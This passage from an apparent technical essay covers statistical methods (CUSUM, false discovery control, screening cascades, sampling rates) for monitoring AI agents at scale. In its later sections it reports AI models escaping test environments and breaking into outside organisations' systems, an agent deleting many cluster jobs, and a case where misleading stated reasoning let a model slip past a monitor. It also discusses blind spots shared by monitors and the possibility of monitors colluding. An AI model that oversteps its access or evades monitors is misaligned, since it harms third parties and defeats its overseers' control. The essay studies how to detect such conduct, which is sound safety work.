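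Letters about these alerts reached the trusts a median of 15 weeks after the CUSUM crossed its threshold. A company that gets its flag counts daily can avoid most of this wait, but only if someone is free to read the batch of trajectories when the alarm comes.

The NHS now uses CUSUM in maternity care. NHS England's chart guide, *Annex 3*, describes a detector tuned to a doubling of the national rate, which gives an amber signal at 95% confidence and a red one at 99%. According to Digital Health's *NHS maternity dashboard launched to prevent tragedies*, a retrospective analysis found that the system would have signaled at four places with serious failures, including East Kent and Nottingham. A test on known failures doesn't show how often the system would have signaled at well-run units.

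### Early tests on language models

Few studies have applied these methods to language models or agents, and most are from 2026. They look for shifts in inputs, declining quality or failed tasks, and none tracks the rate of misbehavior across thousands of customers.

*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) runs CUSUM on how surprising an agent's recorded activity is, and reports that the detector needs recalibration for every deployment. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) uses bets instead, arguing that classic methods are impractical for the inputs and outputs of generative AI because they usually require the distribution before the change to be known or simple. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) sets alarm thresholds empirically for monitoring safety classifiers,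 but tests its components separately rather than as one working system.

*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) looked for declines within long dialogues. The researchers developed their detectors on GPT-4o-mini and applied them unchanged to two other models. CUSUM detected 6 of 18 planned declines in one model and 1 of 18 in the other. A simpler threshold on a different measure signaled for 11 of the 18 declines in the first model and 16 in the second, but it also signaled in 6 and 3, respectively, of the 12 dialogues where nothing had changed. These rates are rough because there were so few dialogues, but a company that reuses one model's settings for the next could miss most changes.

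### When the baseline is wrong

A change in agents' tasks can look like misbehavior. Suppose the monitor puts weak flags on 0.5% of harmless coding tasks and 5% of harmless security tests. A customer with 100 trajectories a day gets one flag a day on average if a ninth of the work is security testing. If that share grows to a third, the customer gets two, and CUSUM responds to this exactly as it does to the faulty update. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) warns that averages can also give false confidence when tasks vary this much. In this example, a drop in security testing could hide a rise in misbehavior by reducing the number of false flags.

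Hospitals handle this with risk adjustment, which compares the deaths in a group with the number expected for patients of that kind. The company can likewise calculate an expected number of flags, E, from each day's mix of tasks. To detect a doubling, it then scores a day with x flags as 0.693x − E. When a third of the work is security testing, E is 2, so a day with two flags lowers the total by 0.61 instead of raising it.

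The adjustment should depend only on what customers ask for. If the company sorted trajectories by what the agents did, an agent that began attacking systems without permission would count as doing security work. The expected number of flags would then rise with the actual number, and the chart would not show the misbehavior.

Releasing a new model can raise flag rates for all customers on the same day. If the new model's harmless trajectories get twice as many weak flags, nearly all 100,000 customer streams will raise alarms within a couple of months. The company can treat these as a single alarm, read one batch of trajectories and then set new baselines. If it resets the baselines without reading any trajectories, it will treat as normal any misbehavior the new model introduced.

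Regularly updating the baseline creates a similar risk. Flags that increase by 5% a month double in 14 months, but a CUSUM that uses the previous month as its baseline never measures an increase of more than about 5%, well below the 44% at which its total begins to rise. A fixed baseline would reveal the trend, although harmless changes would also accumulate. But even a fixed baseline fails if it was measured after the problem started. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, reasoning began to decline at the first turn of the dialogue, so the baseline period already included the decline. Spiegelhalter and colleagues recommend comparing each hospital both with its own past and with other hospitals. Comparing similar customers could likewise reveal one whose agents have always misbehaved, but not a problem that all customers share.

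Baselines can also be wrong by chance. The Taunton and Somerset trust had 37 cases of a resistant bloodstream infection in one year and 23 in the next. The government used the lower figure as the baseline for the trust's targets, and the trust had 40, 41 and 38 cases in the following three years. If the company estimates baselines from 30 days of flags, about 3,500 of its 100,000 customers will get a baseline that is at least a third too low. Their totals would drift upward even if nothing changed, and most would raise a false alarm within about a year. The company would then get roughly ten of these false alarms a day, when it planned for one. Longer baseline periods reduce the problem, as does moving each estimate part of the way toward the population average, which Spiegelhalter and colleagues suggest.

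Repeated alarms may indicate such errors. Cecil and colleagues report that trusts found deficient care after 75% of single alerts, but after only 52% of repeated alerts for the same condition within a year. There were few repeated alerts, so the difference could be due to chance.

Even with a perfect baseline, a detector that tracks rates can't catch a single catastrophic event. If one of the customer's agents deletes a production database and gets the day's only weak flag, the CUSUM total goes down by 0.31, because one flag a day is normal. The customer would need 12 flags in one day to move the total from zero to a threshold of 6.9.

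## False discovery control for batches and streams

False discovery control limits the share of alarms that are false, unlike a change detector's average run length. A company can apply it to a batch of trajectories, its customers or a list of suspected behaviors. Some versions work on results that arrive one at a time.

### The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure

The Bonferroni correction limits the chance of even one false finding, which makes sense when a single mistake would invalidate the overall conclusion. Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, argued that many tasks don't need such strictness. For example, researchers who screen chemicals for possible drugs can tolerate some false leads, as long as these don't overload follow-up testing. Benjamini and Hochberg proposed limiting the false discovery rate instead, which is the expected share of findings that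 are false, counted as zero when there are no findings.

Suppose the company tests ten trajectories and wants a false discovery rate of at most 20%. The procedure has four steps:

1. Sort the ten p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Give each rank a limit: 0.02 for the first, 0.04 for the second, and so on up to 0.20 for the tenth.
3. Find the last rank at which the p-value is no higher than its limit.
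4. Report that trajectory and all those before it.

| Rank | P-value | Limit | Within limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.003 | 0.02 | yes |
| 2 | 0.015 | 0.04 | yes |
| 3 | 0.068 | 0.06 | no |
| 4 | 0.074 | 0.08 | yes |
| 5 | 0.090 | 0.10 | yes |
| 6 | 0.150 | 0.12 | no |
| 7 | 0.180 | 0.14 | no |
| 8 | 0.410 | 0.16 | no |
| 9 | 0.660 | 0.18 | no |
| 10 | 0.870 | 0.20 | no |

The fifth-ranked p-value is the last one within its limit, so the company reports the first five trajectories, including the third, whose p-value exceeds its own limit. With a Bonferroni correction, the limit would be 0.02 for every trajectory, and the company would report two. With no correction, it would report the seven trajectories with p-values below 0.20.

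The limits come from estimating the share of findings that are false. If all ten trajectories were harmless, a cutoff of 0.09 would produce 0.9 false findings on average. The cutoff produces five findings, so at most about 18% of them should be false. Extending the list to seven would require a cutoff of 0.18 and raise the estimate to 1.8/7, or about 26%. The procedure picks the longest list whose estimated share is no higher than the target. With m tests and a target of q, the limit at rank k is kq/m.

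Benjamini and Hochberg applied their procedure to a trial of heart attack drugs that had made 15 comparisons. At the 5% level, the Bonferroni limit was 0.0033, which left three findings. Lower mortality had a p-value of 0.0095, so it missed that limit, but the new procedure added it as a fourth finding because the limit for the fourth-smallest p-value was 0.013.

### Ten bad trajectories among 10 million

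The company with 10 million trajectories a day, 10 of them bad, might hope to report about 10 findings a day at a false discovery rate of 20%. To report ten, the tenth-smallest p-value must be at most 10 × 0.2/10,000,000, or 2 in 10 million. Conformal p-values that small require about 5 million harmless calibration trajectories. With that many, the company could report findings only on days when it had at least ten. Reporting a single finding requires a p-value of at most 2 in 100 million, which takes 50 million calibration trajectories.

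The monitor is a bigger obstacle than the data because it doesn't separate bad trajectories from harmless ones well enough. In the toy model, where bad trajectories score 3 standard deviations higher on average than harmless ones, only about 2% of bad trajectories have a p-value of 2 in 10 million or less. On an average day, two harmless trajectories and 0.2 bad ones would have p-values that low. The gap between the average scores would have to be about 5.9 standard deviations for eight of the ten bad trajectories to reach that threshold.

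Even with exact p-values, the procedure would report nothing on about three days in four. On the remaining days, nearly 80% of its findings would be false on average. This doesn't violate the 20% limit, because the rate averages over all days and counts those without findings as zero. Benjamini and Hochberg defined it this way because no procedure can limit the share of false findings on only the days with findings, since every finding is false if all trajectories are harmless. A company would therefore be wrong to read "20%" as a promise that four in five reported trajectories are bad.

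Improved versions of the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure add almost nothing when only one trajectory in a million is bad. Goeman (2026), in *A Uniform Improvement of the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure via e-Closure*, presents one that never yields fewer findings than the original and sometimes yields more. On a data set with 4,289 tests, it raised the number of findings at the 5% level from 767 to 801. The gain comes mainly when many of the tested hypotheses are false, which in monitoring would mean many bad trajectories.

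### How rare and weak a signal can be

Perhaps the company could at least find out whether a batch contains any bad trajectories, without identifying them. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, studied when this is possible. They consider n scores, of which a share n^(−β) come from a normal distribution whose mean is higher by √(2r log n). A larger β means rarer signals and a larger r means stronger ones. As n grows, detection becomes reliable if r is above a boundary and impossible for any method if it is below. For β between 3/4 and 1, the boundary is

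r = (1 − √(1 − β))²

For the company, n is 10 million and the share is one in a million, so β is 6/7 and the boundary is about 0.39. That corresponds to a gap of 3.5 standard deviations, which is larger than the toy monitor's gap of 3.

The boundary is optimistic for a batch of this size, because it describes what happens as n grows without limit. With a gap of 3.5, about one harmless trajectory and 0.4 bad ones per day would score more than 5.2 standard deviations above the harmless average, so nobody could reliably distinguish such a day from one with no bad trajectories.

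Donoho and Jin also analyzed higher criticism, a method that reaches the boundary even when the rarity and strength of the signals are unknown. It compares the share of significant results with the share expected by chance at many significance levels and uses the largest standardized difference. The method develops an idea of the statistician John Tukey. In his example, a psychologist ran 250 tests and found 11 results significant at the 5% level, fewer than the 12.5 expected by chance alone. Higher criticism does best with signals that are weak but less rare. When β is above 3/4, as it is here, looking only at the highest score works as well in the limit. *Statistical Limits of Sparse Mixture Detection* (2021) notes that higher criticism also reaches the boundary in many settings where the scores aren't normal.

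Pooling a year of data would help in principle. About 69 harmless and 23 bad trajectories would score above 5.5, and an excess of 23 would be unlikely to arise by chance. But to recognize the excess, the company would have to know how many harmless trajectories to expect above 5.5. The rate is about 2 in 100 million, and estimating it to within 10% would take about 5 billion harmless trajectories.

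### A share or a number

False discovery control is more useful when bad cases are less rare and the company can gather more evidence on each. Suppose each of its 100,000 customers normally has one weak flag a day on its agents, or 30 in a 30-day month, and the rate doubles for 100 customers. If flags arrive independently, a Bonferroni correction at 20% reports customers with at least 59 flags and finds about 57 of the 100. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure at 20% lowers the threshold to 52 flags and finds about 86, but it also reports about 17 customers whose agents haven't changed.

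Checking these 103 customers at 50 trajectories each takes more than 5,000 reviews. The company set aside only 50 reviews a day for change alarms, enough to check 30 customers a month. It could instead list the 30 customers with the most flags, whatever their p-values. The table compares the two policies.

| Customers whose rate doubled | Alarms at a 20% false discovery rate | Alarms from a top-30 list |
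|---|---|---|
| 0 | none in at least 80% of months | 30, all false |
| 100 | about 103, of which 17 false | 30, almost all correct |
| 1,000 | about 1,100, of which 150 false | 30, almost all correct |

A false discovery limit caps the share of reviews that are wasted, on average, but the number of wasted reviews can still grow with the number of real problems. A top-30 list fixes the number of reviews but not the share that are wasted. The company can't tell from it whether it has 30 problems or 1,000, and reviewers have to read the whole list even in a quiet month. A company could use both methods, planning the month's reviews from the top 30 and using the list produced under the false discovery limit to decide whether it needs more reviewers.

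For single trajectories, the company should prefer a top-k list to a false discovery limit. In the toy model, the 500 highest-scoring trajectories a day contain about 1.9 bad ones, so more than 99% of the reviews go to harmless trajectories. A 20% false discovery limit would avoid most of those reviews, but it would also miss nearly all of the bad trajectories that the list catches. The limit makes sense only if a false finding does harm beyond the time it takes to read, for example if the company suspends a customer's agents without a review.

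### When decisions can't wait

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure needs the whole batch to set a cutoff. If the company runs it at midnight, an agent that starts deleting files in the morning can keep deleting them all day. Online methods test each trajectory as it arrives, using a threshold based only on earlier results.

Fixed thresholds don't control the false discovery rate. *SAFFRON* (Ramdas, Zrnic and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a company that runs 1,000 product experiments in a week, each at the 5% level. The company could easily end up with 80 findings, 50 of them false.

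Dean Foster and Robert Stine introduced the first online method, alpha-investing, which keeps an allowance for error and updates it after each test. Under the rule in *Generalized Alpha Investing* (2013), a test at level a that finds nothing reduces the allowance by a/(1 − a), and a finding adds at most the target rate. Suppose the company starts with an allowance of 0.10, has a target of 20%, and tests every trajectory at the 1% level. Each test without a finding reduces the allowance by 0.0101, so after nine of them 0.009 is left, too little for a tenth. One finding could have added 0.20, enough for another 19 tests. *Controlling False Discoveries During Interactive Data Exploration* (2016) states that testing stops when the allowance reaches zero.

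Alpha-investing limits a modified false discovery rate, which is the expected number of false findings divided by the sum of the expected number of all findings and a small constant. *Online Rules for Control of False Discovery Rate and False Discovery Exceedance* (2016) shows that this rate can differ greatly from the false discovery rate when results vary a lot. The modified rate may suit a company better because, over a year with many findings, it is close to the share of all findings that were false, and days without findings don't improve it.

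LORD, a method from *On Online Control of False Discovery Rate* (2015), limits the false discovery rate itself when the p-values are independent. In the version that Ramdas and colleagues describe, the company adds up the levels of all its tests so far, divides by the number of findings (or by 1 if there are none), and keeps this ratio below the target. Each finding releases a new allowance, which LORD spreads over later tests in ever smaller portions. SAFFRON, their own method, uses less of the allowance on promising tests. With its usual setting, it counts only the levels of tests with p-values above 0.5, and doubles them. Harmless trajectories have p-values above 0.5 half the time, so doubling keeps their total about right. Bad trajectories rarely do, so testing them uses little of the allowance.

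That saving matters only if bad cases are common. Rebjock, Kurt and colleagues report in *Online false discovery rate control for anomaly detection in time series* (2021) that SAFFRON slightly beats LORD when more than about half of the cases are anomalies, and that both do equally badly when anomalies are rare. The thresholds shrink until the next finding, and if that takes too long, they become so small that no finding is possible, which statisticians call alpha-death. With the standard portions and a target of 20%, LORD's threshold a million trajectories after its first finding would be about 5 in a billion. In the toy model, only about 0.3% of bad trajectories would cross it.

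One remedy is to forget the past gradually. An earlier method with decaying memory multiplied the weight of each past result by a factor δ, slightly below 1, at every step. But its thresholds still shrank after a finding, and its authors suggested pausing the tests until the old results had faded. A monitor that paused would miss even blatant misbehavior. Rebjock and colleagues instead proved that the threshold never has to fall below

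αη(1 − δ)

where α is the target and η is a constant that they add to the number of findings.

The simulations used series of 20,000 observations, with a false discovery target of 10% and δ at 0.99. As anomalies became rarer, down to 1 in 10,000, the recall of the older methods fell toward zero. The new versions still found a substantial fraction of the anomalies, but their precision fell. On real server data, where about 4% of the time points were anomalous, the new versions had higher recall than the older methods at strict targets.

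The guarantee would mean very little for the company. The company could set α to 20%, η to 1 and δ to 0.99975 to keep the threshold from falling below 5 in 100,000, the rate that fits its 500 reviews. The method's memory would then cover about 4,000 trajectories, which would rarely include a bad one. The expected number of false findings in that window would be 0.2, and 0.2 divided by η is within the 20% target even if every finding is false. The company would get about 500 false flags a day, just as with a fixed threshold. Rebjock and colleagues likewise found that their methods traded recall for precision about as well as fixed thresholds did. They claim that their methods have the advantage of letting users choose a precision target in advance without labeled data, but that advantage largely disappears when bad cases are this rare.

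An online guarantee can also fail because of a programming mistake. *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (2025) presents a computer-checked proof that an online method controls the false discovery rate, but warns that software can silently violate the proof's assumptions. In its example, a language model writes code that trains on the validation data, which makes the p-values too small. Training a monitor on the harmless trajectories in its calibration set would be a similar mistake. The monitor would probably give those trajectories unusually low scores, so new harmless ones would look suspicious by comparison.

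### Agents that share a model

The methods so far need independent p-values or, for Benjamini–Hochberg, certain forms of positive dependence. The p-values from a company's agents may meet neither condition, because thousands of agents run on the same model and one change to it can alter all their scores on the same day. For p-values with arbitrary dependence, the standard correction divides the target by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m, which is about 16.7 for 10 million tests. To report ten findings, the company would then need p-values no larger than about 1.2 in 100 million, which would require about 83 million calibration trajectories.

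E-values don't need this correction. Wang and Ramdas (2020), in *False discovery rate control with e-values*, introduced a version of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, called e-BH, that works with any dependence. It sorts the e-values from largest to smallest and reports the longest list of k findings in which every e-value is at least

m/(αk)

where α is the target. For ten findings among 10 million at 20%, each e-value must be at least 5 million.

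The proof bounds the share of false findings. If the list has R findings, each false one adds 1/R to that share. A false finding's e-value e is at least m/(αR), so 1/R is at most αe/m. The share of false findings is therefore at most the sum of αe/m over all harmless trajectories. Each harmless e-value averages at most 1 and there are at most m of them, so the average of this sum is at most α. This holds even if the e-values are dependent, because the average of a sum is always the sum of the averages.

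The e-values still have to be valid. If a new model makes harmless trajectories look more suspicious and their e-values average 1.5, the 20% limit becomes 30%. The limit also applies only to the average share of findings that are false. With strong dependence, a company could have no false findings on four days and only false findings on the fifth, perhaps thousands of them. That satisfies a 20% limit but far exceeds the alarm budget.

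The proof also works for any shorter list that meets the same requirement. The company that can check only 30 of its 100,000 customers could report any 30 whose e-values are all at least 100,000/(0.2 × 30), or about 16,700, and the false discovery limit would still hold. If more than 30 qualify, the company could use other information to choose among them. Wang and Ramdas point out that p-values don't allow this much freedom, even when they are independent.

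The e-BH method has lower recall than the original procedure. A p-value can be converted to an e-value with the formula 1/√p − 1. A p-value of 2 in 10 million, low enough for the original procedure to report ten findings, becomes an e-value of only about 2,200. Reaching the required 5 million would take a p-value of about 4 in 100 trillion. The method is therefore most attractive when the monitor produces e-values directly, as a betting test does when it adds up evidence across steps. Even then, *Boosting e-BH via conditional calibration* (2024) reports that the actual false discovery rate is often far below the target, which suggests that the method is stricter than necessary. *Bringing closure to FDR control* (Xu, Fischer and Ramdas, 2025) presents a version that usually reports more findings with the same guarantee. For decisions that can't wait, *e-GAI* (2025) adapts LORD and SAFFRON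 to e-values.

### Testing patterns of behavior

A company can test a few dozen statements about how a model behaves instead of testing 10 million trajectories. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments at Google DeepMind that did this, using a language model to look for patterns in another model's behavior. One task was to find dishes for which a model writes longer recipes in French than in English. Others concerned hedging words, the colors of cats in generated images, images of right-handed people and mirrored patterns.

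Five methods were first tested without any statistical correction, with the searching model itself judging what it had discovered. Each discovery was then checked with 100 new queries to the model being studied. The methods had estimated false discovery rates of 0.4 to 0.95, apparently because models tend to mistake a few striking examples for a pattern.

The researchers then split the query budget, using half to find patterns and half to test them with e-BH at a target false discovery rate of 10%. This brought the rate down to around the target, but true discoveries fell by 36% on average.

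Part of the loss arises because e-BH requires the number of hypotheses to be fixed in advance. If the company allows for 100 and the search tests only 25, every finding needs four times as much evidence as it would if the company had allowed for 25. But using the actual number isn't safe, because a search might stop proposing hypotheses as soon as one looks strong. The number of hypotheses, and therefore the evidence required, would then be low just when a false pattern looks strong by chance.

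DISCO, the paper's own method, allows the correction to use the number of hypotheses actually tested, but it restricts the search. In each round, the searching model picks an old hypothesis or proposes a new one, and a second agent writes queries to test it. DISCO converts the resulting p-value to an e-value and multiplies it by the evidence from earlier rounds. In the experiments, DISCO stopped testing a hypothesis once its evidence reached 50 or after three rounds. The model that chose hypotheses received only the broad range the evidence fell into, not the answers to the queries. When the queries ran out, DISCO applied e-BH to the hypotheses it had tested, with an adjusted target for the false discovery rate.

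The method assumes that the hypotheses are frozen, that the searching model has only limited access to the evidence, that the p-values of false patterns follow a known distribution, and that the studied model's answers don't depend on earlier queries. In one variant, the searching model was also given the answers, which weakened the guarantee. The guarantee also has a small chance of failing, about 3% on average in the experiments.

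With a target false discovery rate of 10%, DISCO made 7.1 verified discoveries per run on the text tasks and 6.9 on the image tasks. A similar method that fixed the number of hypotheses in advance made 4.4 and 4.1. But a simpler method that tested each hypothesis separately, with no correction for their number, made 7.9 and 5.9, and its estimated false discovery rate was about 1%. The searching models seem to have proposed mostly real patterns once they had to test them, so there were few false discoveries for a correction to remove. In simulations where real patterns were rare, the simpler method did exceed the limit.

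The company can accept much smaller e-values if it tests patterns of behavior instead of individual trajectories. Ten findings among 50 hypotheses at a 10% target need e-values of at least 50, compared with 5 million for ten trajectories among 10 million. The company could test, for instance, whether a model deletes more than the user asked when a request is vague. But DISCO needs new queries to a model that stays the same, so it can't run on stored trajectories alone, and an agent that remembers earlier sessions would violate its assumptions. A behavior that occurs once in a million runs would also take millions of queries to show up. The DeepMind experiments also didn't look for misbehavior, which may be harder to define and verify than a cat's color.

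### Errors of unequal weight

All of these methods count findings equally, regardless of how serious they are. A list with eight true findings of misfiled documents and two false accusations of data theft meets a 20% limit, even though every serious finding on it is false. The company could apply a separate limit to each kind of misbehavior, but each kind would then have fewer true findings to offset its false ones.

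Another answer is to multiply each e-value by a weight before applying e-BH, as Wang and Ramdas do. The weights must average 1, and the company must choose them before seeing the evidence. It might give a weight of 5.5 to the tenth of its trajectories in which agents handle money or customer data, and 0.5 to the rest. For ten findings at 20%, a high-stakes trajectory would then need an e-value of about 900,000 instead of 5 million, and any other trajectory would need 10 million. Benjamini and Hochberg developed a similar procedure for p-values in 1997. With the same weights, the toy monitor's recall for high-stakes trajectories at the cutoff for ten findings would rise from about 2% to 4%.

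These weights make serious misbehavior easier to report, but a false accusation of data theft still counts the same as a false report of a misfiled document. The weights also don't account for the harm from missed misbehavior. To account for both kinds of error, the company has to estimate the harm each would do, as it does when it sets a threshold by expected harm.

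## Staged screening and sampling

False discovery control limits how many of a monitor's findings are false, but it doesn't make the monitor better at telling bad trajectories from harmless ones. A company can improve that by using more computing power on the trajectories that need a closer look. In a cascade, a filter that needs little computing power checks every trajectory, a stronger model checks those the filter flags, and people review the ones that remain.

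### How the rates multiply

Suppose the company with 10 million trajectories a day uses a filter with 95% recall and a 2% false positive rate, and the stronger model flags 90% of the bad trajectories it receives and 0.24% of the harmless ones.

| Stage | Harmless trajectories received a day | Bad trajectories received a day |
|---|---|---|
| Filter | 9,999,990 | 10 |
| Stronger model | 200,000 | 9.5 |
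| Reviewers | 480 | 8.6 |

The reviewers get about 489 alarms a day, which fits their budget of 500. The rates for the whole chain are products of the rates at each stage:

recall = 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5%

false positive rate = 0.02 × 0.0024 = 4.8 in 100,000

The toy monitor from the budget calculations had only 19% recall at about the same false positive rate. But recall shrinks with every stage, and no later stage can recover a trajectory that the filter dropped. Five stages with 95% recall each would keep only 77% of the bad trajectories. The filter should therefore have a loose threshold, since its false positives use computing power rather than reviewers' time.

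### What each stage costs

If the stronger model is the three-model combination that Apollo Research tested, running it on every trajectory would cost $8.9 million a day, while running it on only the 2% that the filter flags would cost about $178,000. If the filter costs a tenth of a cent per trajectory and a human review costs $50, the filter adds $10,000 a day and human review adds about $24,000.

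The filter has to be very cheap because it runs on every trajectory. At two cents per trajectory, it would cost $200,000 a day, more than the stronger model. This is one reason to use simple text searches or, as OpenAI does, small detectors that use a model's internal activity.

Loosening the filter is expensive too. If the filter flagged 4% of harmless trajectories instead of 2%, the stronger model would cost another $178,000 a day. If that raised the filter's recall from 95% to 97%, the chain would catch 0.18 more bad trajectories a day, at about $1 million each. The actual gain would be smaller, because the stronger model would need a stricter threshold to keep the alarms within 500.

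### When stages share blind spots

The multiplication is correct only if the company measures each stage on the trajectories that stage receives. Only the 2% of harmless trajectories that look most suspicious, such as authorized security tests, reach the stronger model, and it may wrongly flag them for the same reasons the filter did. Suppose the company measured the 0.24% rate on ordinary traffic, and the two models' scores for harmless trajectories are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5. The stronger model would then flag about 3.4% of the harmless trajectories it receives, and reviewers would get nearly 7,000 alarms a day instead of 489.

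Shared blind spots affect recall differently, making the chain's recall higher than the product of the stages' recalls. Suppose nine in ten bad trajectories are data theft and the rest are unwanted deletions, and that the filter and the stronger model each catch all of the theft and none of the deletions. Each stage has 90% recall. Multiplying gives 81% for the chain, but its true recall is 90% because both stages miss the same cases. However, the chain will never catch a deletion, no matter how many stages with the same blind spot the company adds.

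The overlap matters more when a company runs two monitors side by side and follows up whatever either one flags. If each monitor misses 10% of bad trajectories and their errors are independent, the pair misses only 1%. If they miss the same trajectories, the pair still misses 10%, and the second monitor adds nothing. Given the correlated errors Apollo found, a company that uses one developer's models at every stage should expect considerable overlap.

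Anthropic uses Claude models to monitor Claude models. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April with the model Claude Mythos Preview, considers whether the monitoring models might cooperate with the model they watch and judges this unlikely. In key settings, researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts and found few important misses. They picked a substantial minority of the transcripts by random sampling, text searches or other methods that didn't depend on a model's scores. Such a check can reveal a blind spot that the models share, provided the misbehavior is common enough to turn up in tens of hours of reading.

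Stages can also differ in what they are designed to detect. Mythos Preview twice inadvertently deleted large numbers of jobs on a computing cluster. The first stage of Anthropic's monitoring flagged both incidents, but the second stage didn't pass them on to researchers, probably because the company had designed it to focus on the most dangerous kinds of misbehavior. High average recall at the second stage would not have helped catch these deletions.

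Two safeguards can also fail together because of a shared setting rather than the models themselves. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a cybersecurity blog's commentary on Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), describes a setting that switched off the classifiers meant to block dangerous biology requests from outside workers who rate Claude's answers. The same setting switched off the log of what the classifiers would have flagged. The gap lasted nearly a year and affected about 133 million exchanges. Anthropic later used a model to search the transcripts it still had. The model flagged 62 that weren't part of authorized testing, and Anthropic found no evidence of concerning misuse in them.

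### A search through 481 million transcripts

Anthropic's search for break-ins by its own models shows how far a cascade can extend human review and where it can fail. The search began after OpenAI disclosed on July 21, 2026 that its models had escaped an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organizations during tests.

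Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September 2026, explains how the company looked for the incidents. It scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. Because there were so many transcripts and the company wanted to disclose any incidents quickly, it relied on an agentic search, in which an AI agent does the looking. The search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic discovered the set in August while gathering material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and found a fourth incident in it, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January.

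In a letter to Anthropic, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, asked which runs the first search had covered and whether the three incidents were the only ones. Both questions mattered because the first search had left out the transcript of a fourth incident. Better models later in the chain could not have found that incident. Choosing which transcripts to scan is a stage with its own recall, and it can lose a whole set of related transcripts at once.

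Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts, about 3,400 times as many as before. These included everything from its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, along with training environments, many tests unrelated to cybersecurity, and the logs of subagents (helpers that an agent starts). The first stage searched for signs of internet access, such as web addresses and public IP addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%), which Claude then reviewed. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

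People could not have done the second stage. At 500 reviews a day, reading 9.2 million transcripts would take about 50 years.

The first stage suited the question unusually well because a model needs internet access to break into an outside system remotely. A transcript with no trace of access is therefore very unlikely to contain a break-in, and the company could discard 98% of the transcripts without judging whether the model had behaved well. Most kinds of misbehavior have no such precondition. An agent can make up test results or delete the wrong files without using a web address, so this filter would usually drop its transcript.

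Finding all four known incidents is weak evidence that the scan has high recall. If they were a random sample of such incidents, recall could still be as low as 47%, at 95% confidence. At that recall, the scan would miss a single further incident slightly more than half the time, though if there were four more, it would miss all of them only about 8% of the time. But the four known incidents weren't a random sample. All of them happened in tests built by the same outside partner, where a misconfiguration had left internet access open, and Anthropic already knew what they looked like. Many more similar break-ins are therefore unlikely, but the scan provides little information about other misbehavior in the same 481 million transcripts.

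In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi objects that Anthropic noticed none of this until events at OpenAI prompted a search. That is a fair criticism of Anthropic's routine monitoring, which had covered few such tests. A retrospective search can fill part of the gap if the records still exist, but only once someone knows what to look for.

Anthropic's newer offline monitors would have missed one of the three incidents the company had studied in depth, because the model's stated reasoning was misleading. Its cyber classifiers, which check for prohibited hacking rather than for misaligned behavior in general, would have blocked all three. Three cases are too few to establish how well either works, but they illustrate why monitors that check for different things can be more useful than two versions of the same monitor.

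### What Anthropic reads in an ordinary week

Anthropic routinely monitors its own staff's agents and samples some traffic much more heavily than the rest. One monitor reads only what the model wrote, including its reasoning. Another also reads the prompt, which contains the instructions and usually the earlier steps. Coverage in April was as follows:

| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share read |
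|---|---|---|
| Responses with extended reasoning, from the most common agent software | Response only | 100% |
| Other responses with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | Response only | 5% |
| Actions from the most common agent software | Prompt and response | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and response | 0.2% |
| All traffic, as an additional sample | Prompt and response | 0.02% |

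The second monitor also reads everything the first one flags. Each monitor flags about 1% of the traffic it reads. A further stage removes 95% of the second monitor's flags, though it also dropped one of five test cases staff had planted. Software then summarizes the remaining flags in several layers, and researchers read about 50 trajectories a week.

If the company with 10 million trajectories a day had the same rates, its first stage would flag 100,000 trajectories and 5,000 would survive the second, which is ten times its alarm budget. Much of the narrowing therefore happens in the layers of summaries, and no person will see the cases they leave out. Anthropic regularly changes the second-stage filters without measuring how the changes affect recall.

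*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, which covers events up to July, gives the same sampling rates as before. A newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, had taken over reading prompts and responses, and roughly half of all text from the common agent software passed through that monitor at some point. Researchers still read about 50 trajectories a week. Anthropic had meanwhile raised its risk rating for misaligned models from "very low" to "low".

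At the end of August, Anthropic announced that it had extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of its most advanced agents. If people still read only 50 trajectories a week, the earlier stages have to discard a larger share of the flags. The worst 50 cases from all traffic should be more serious than the worst 50 from part of it, so wider coverage can still help, but only if the automated stages rank cases well.

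### Whole trajectories or single calls

A sampling rate such as 0.2% means little until the company says what it samples. An agent's software sends the model a new request, or call, for each step. If the company reads 0.2% of whole trajectories, it reads any given one with a probability of 0.2%. If it reads 0.2% of calls instead, the chance that it reads at least one call from a trajectory with 1,000 calls is

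1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰ = 86%

Both samples contain the same number of calls on average, but the second spreads them over far more trajectories, with about two calls from each. If the misbehavior is visible in only one of a trajectory's 1,000 calls, the chance of reading that call is still 0.2%. If it is visible in 100 calls, the chance of reading at least one of them is 18%.

A company that reported "86% of long trajectories monitored" would therefore be correct but very misleading. A more informative report would give the chance of reading at least one call that reveals the misbehavior when there are one, ten or a hundred such calls. At the 25% sampling rate that Anthropic uses for actions from common agent software, those chances are 25%, 94% and almost 100%.

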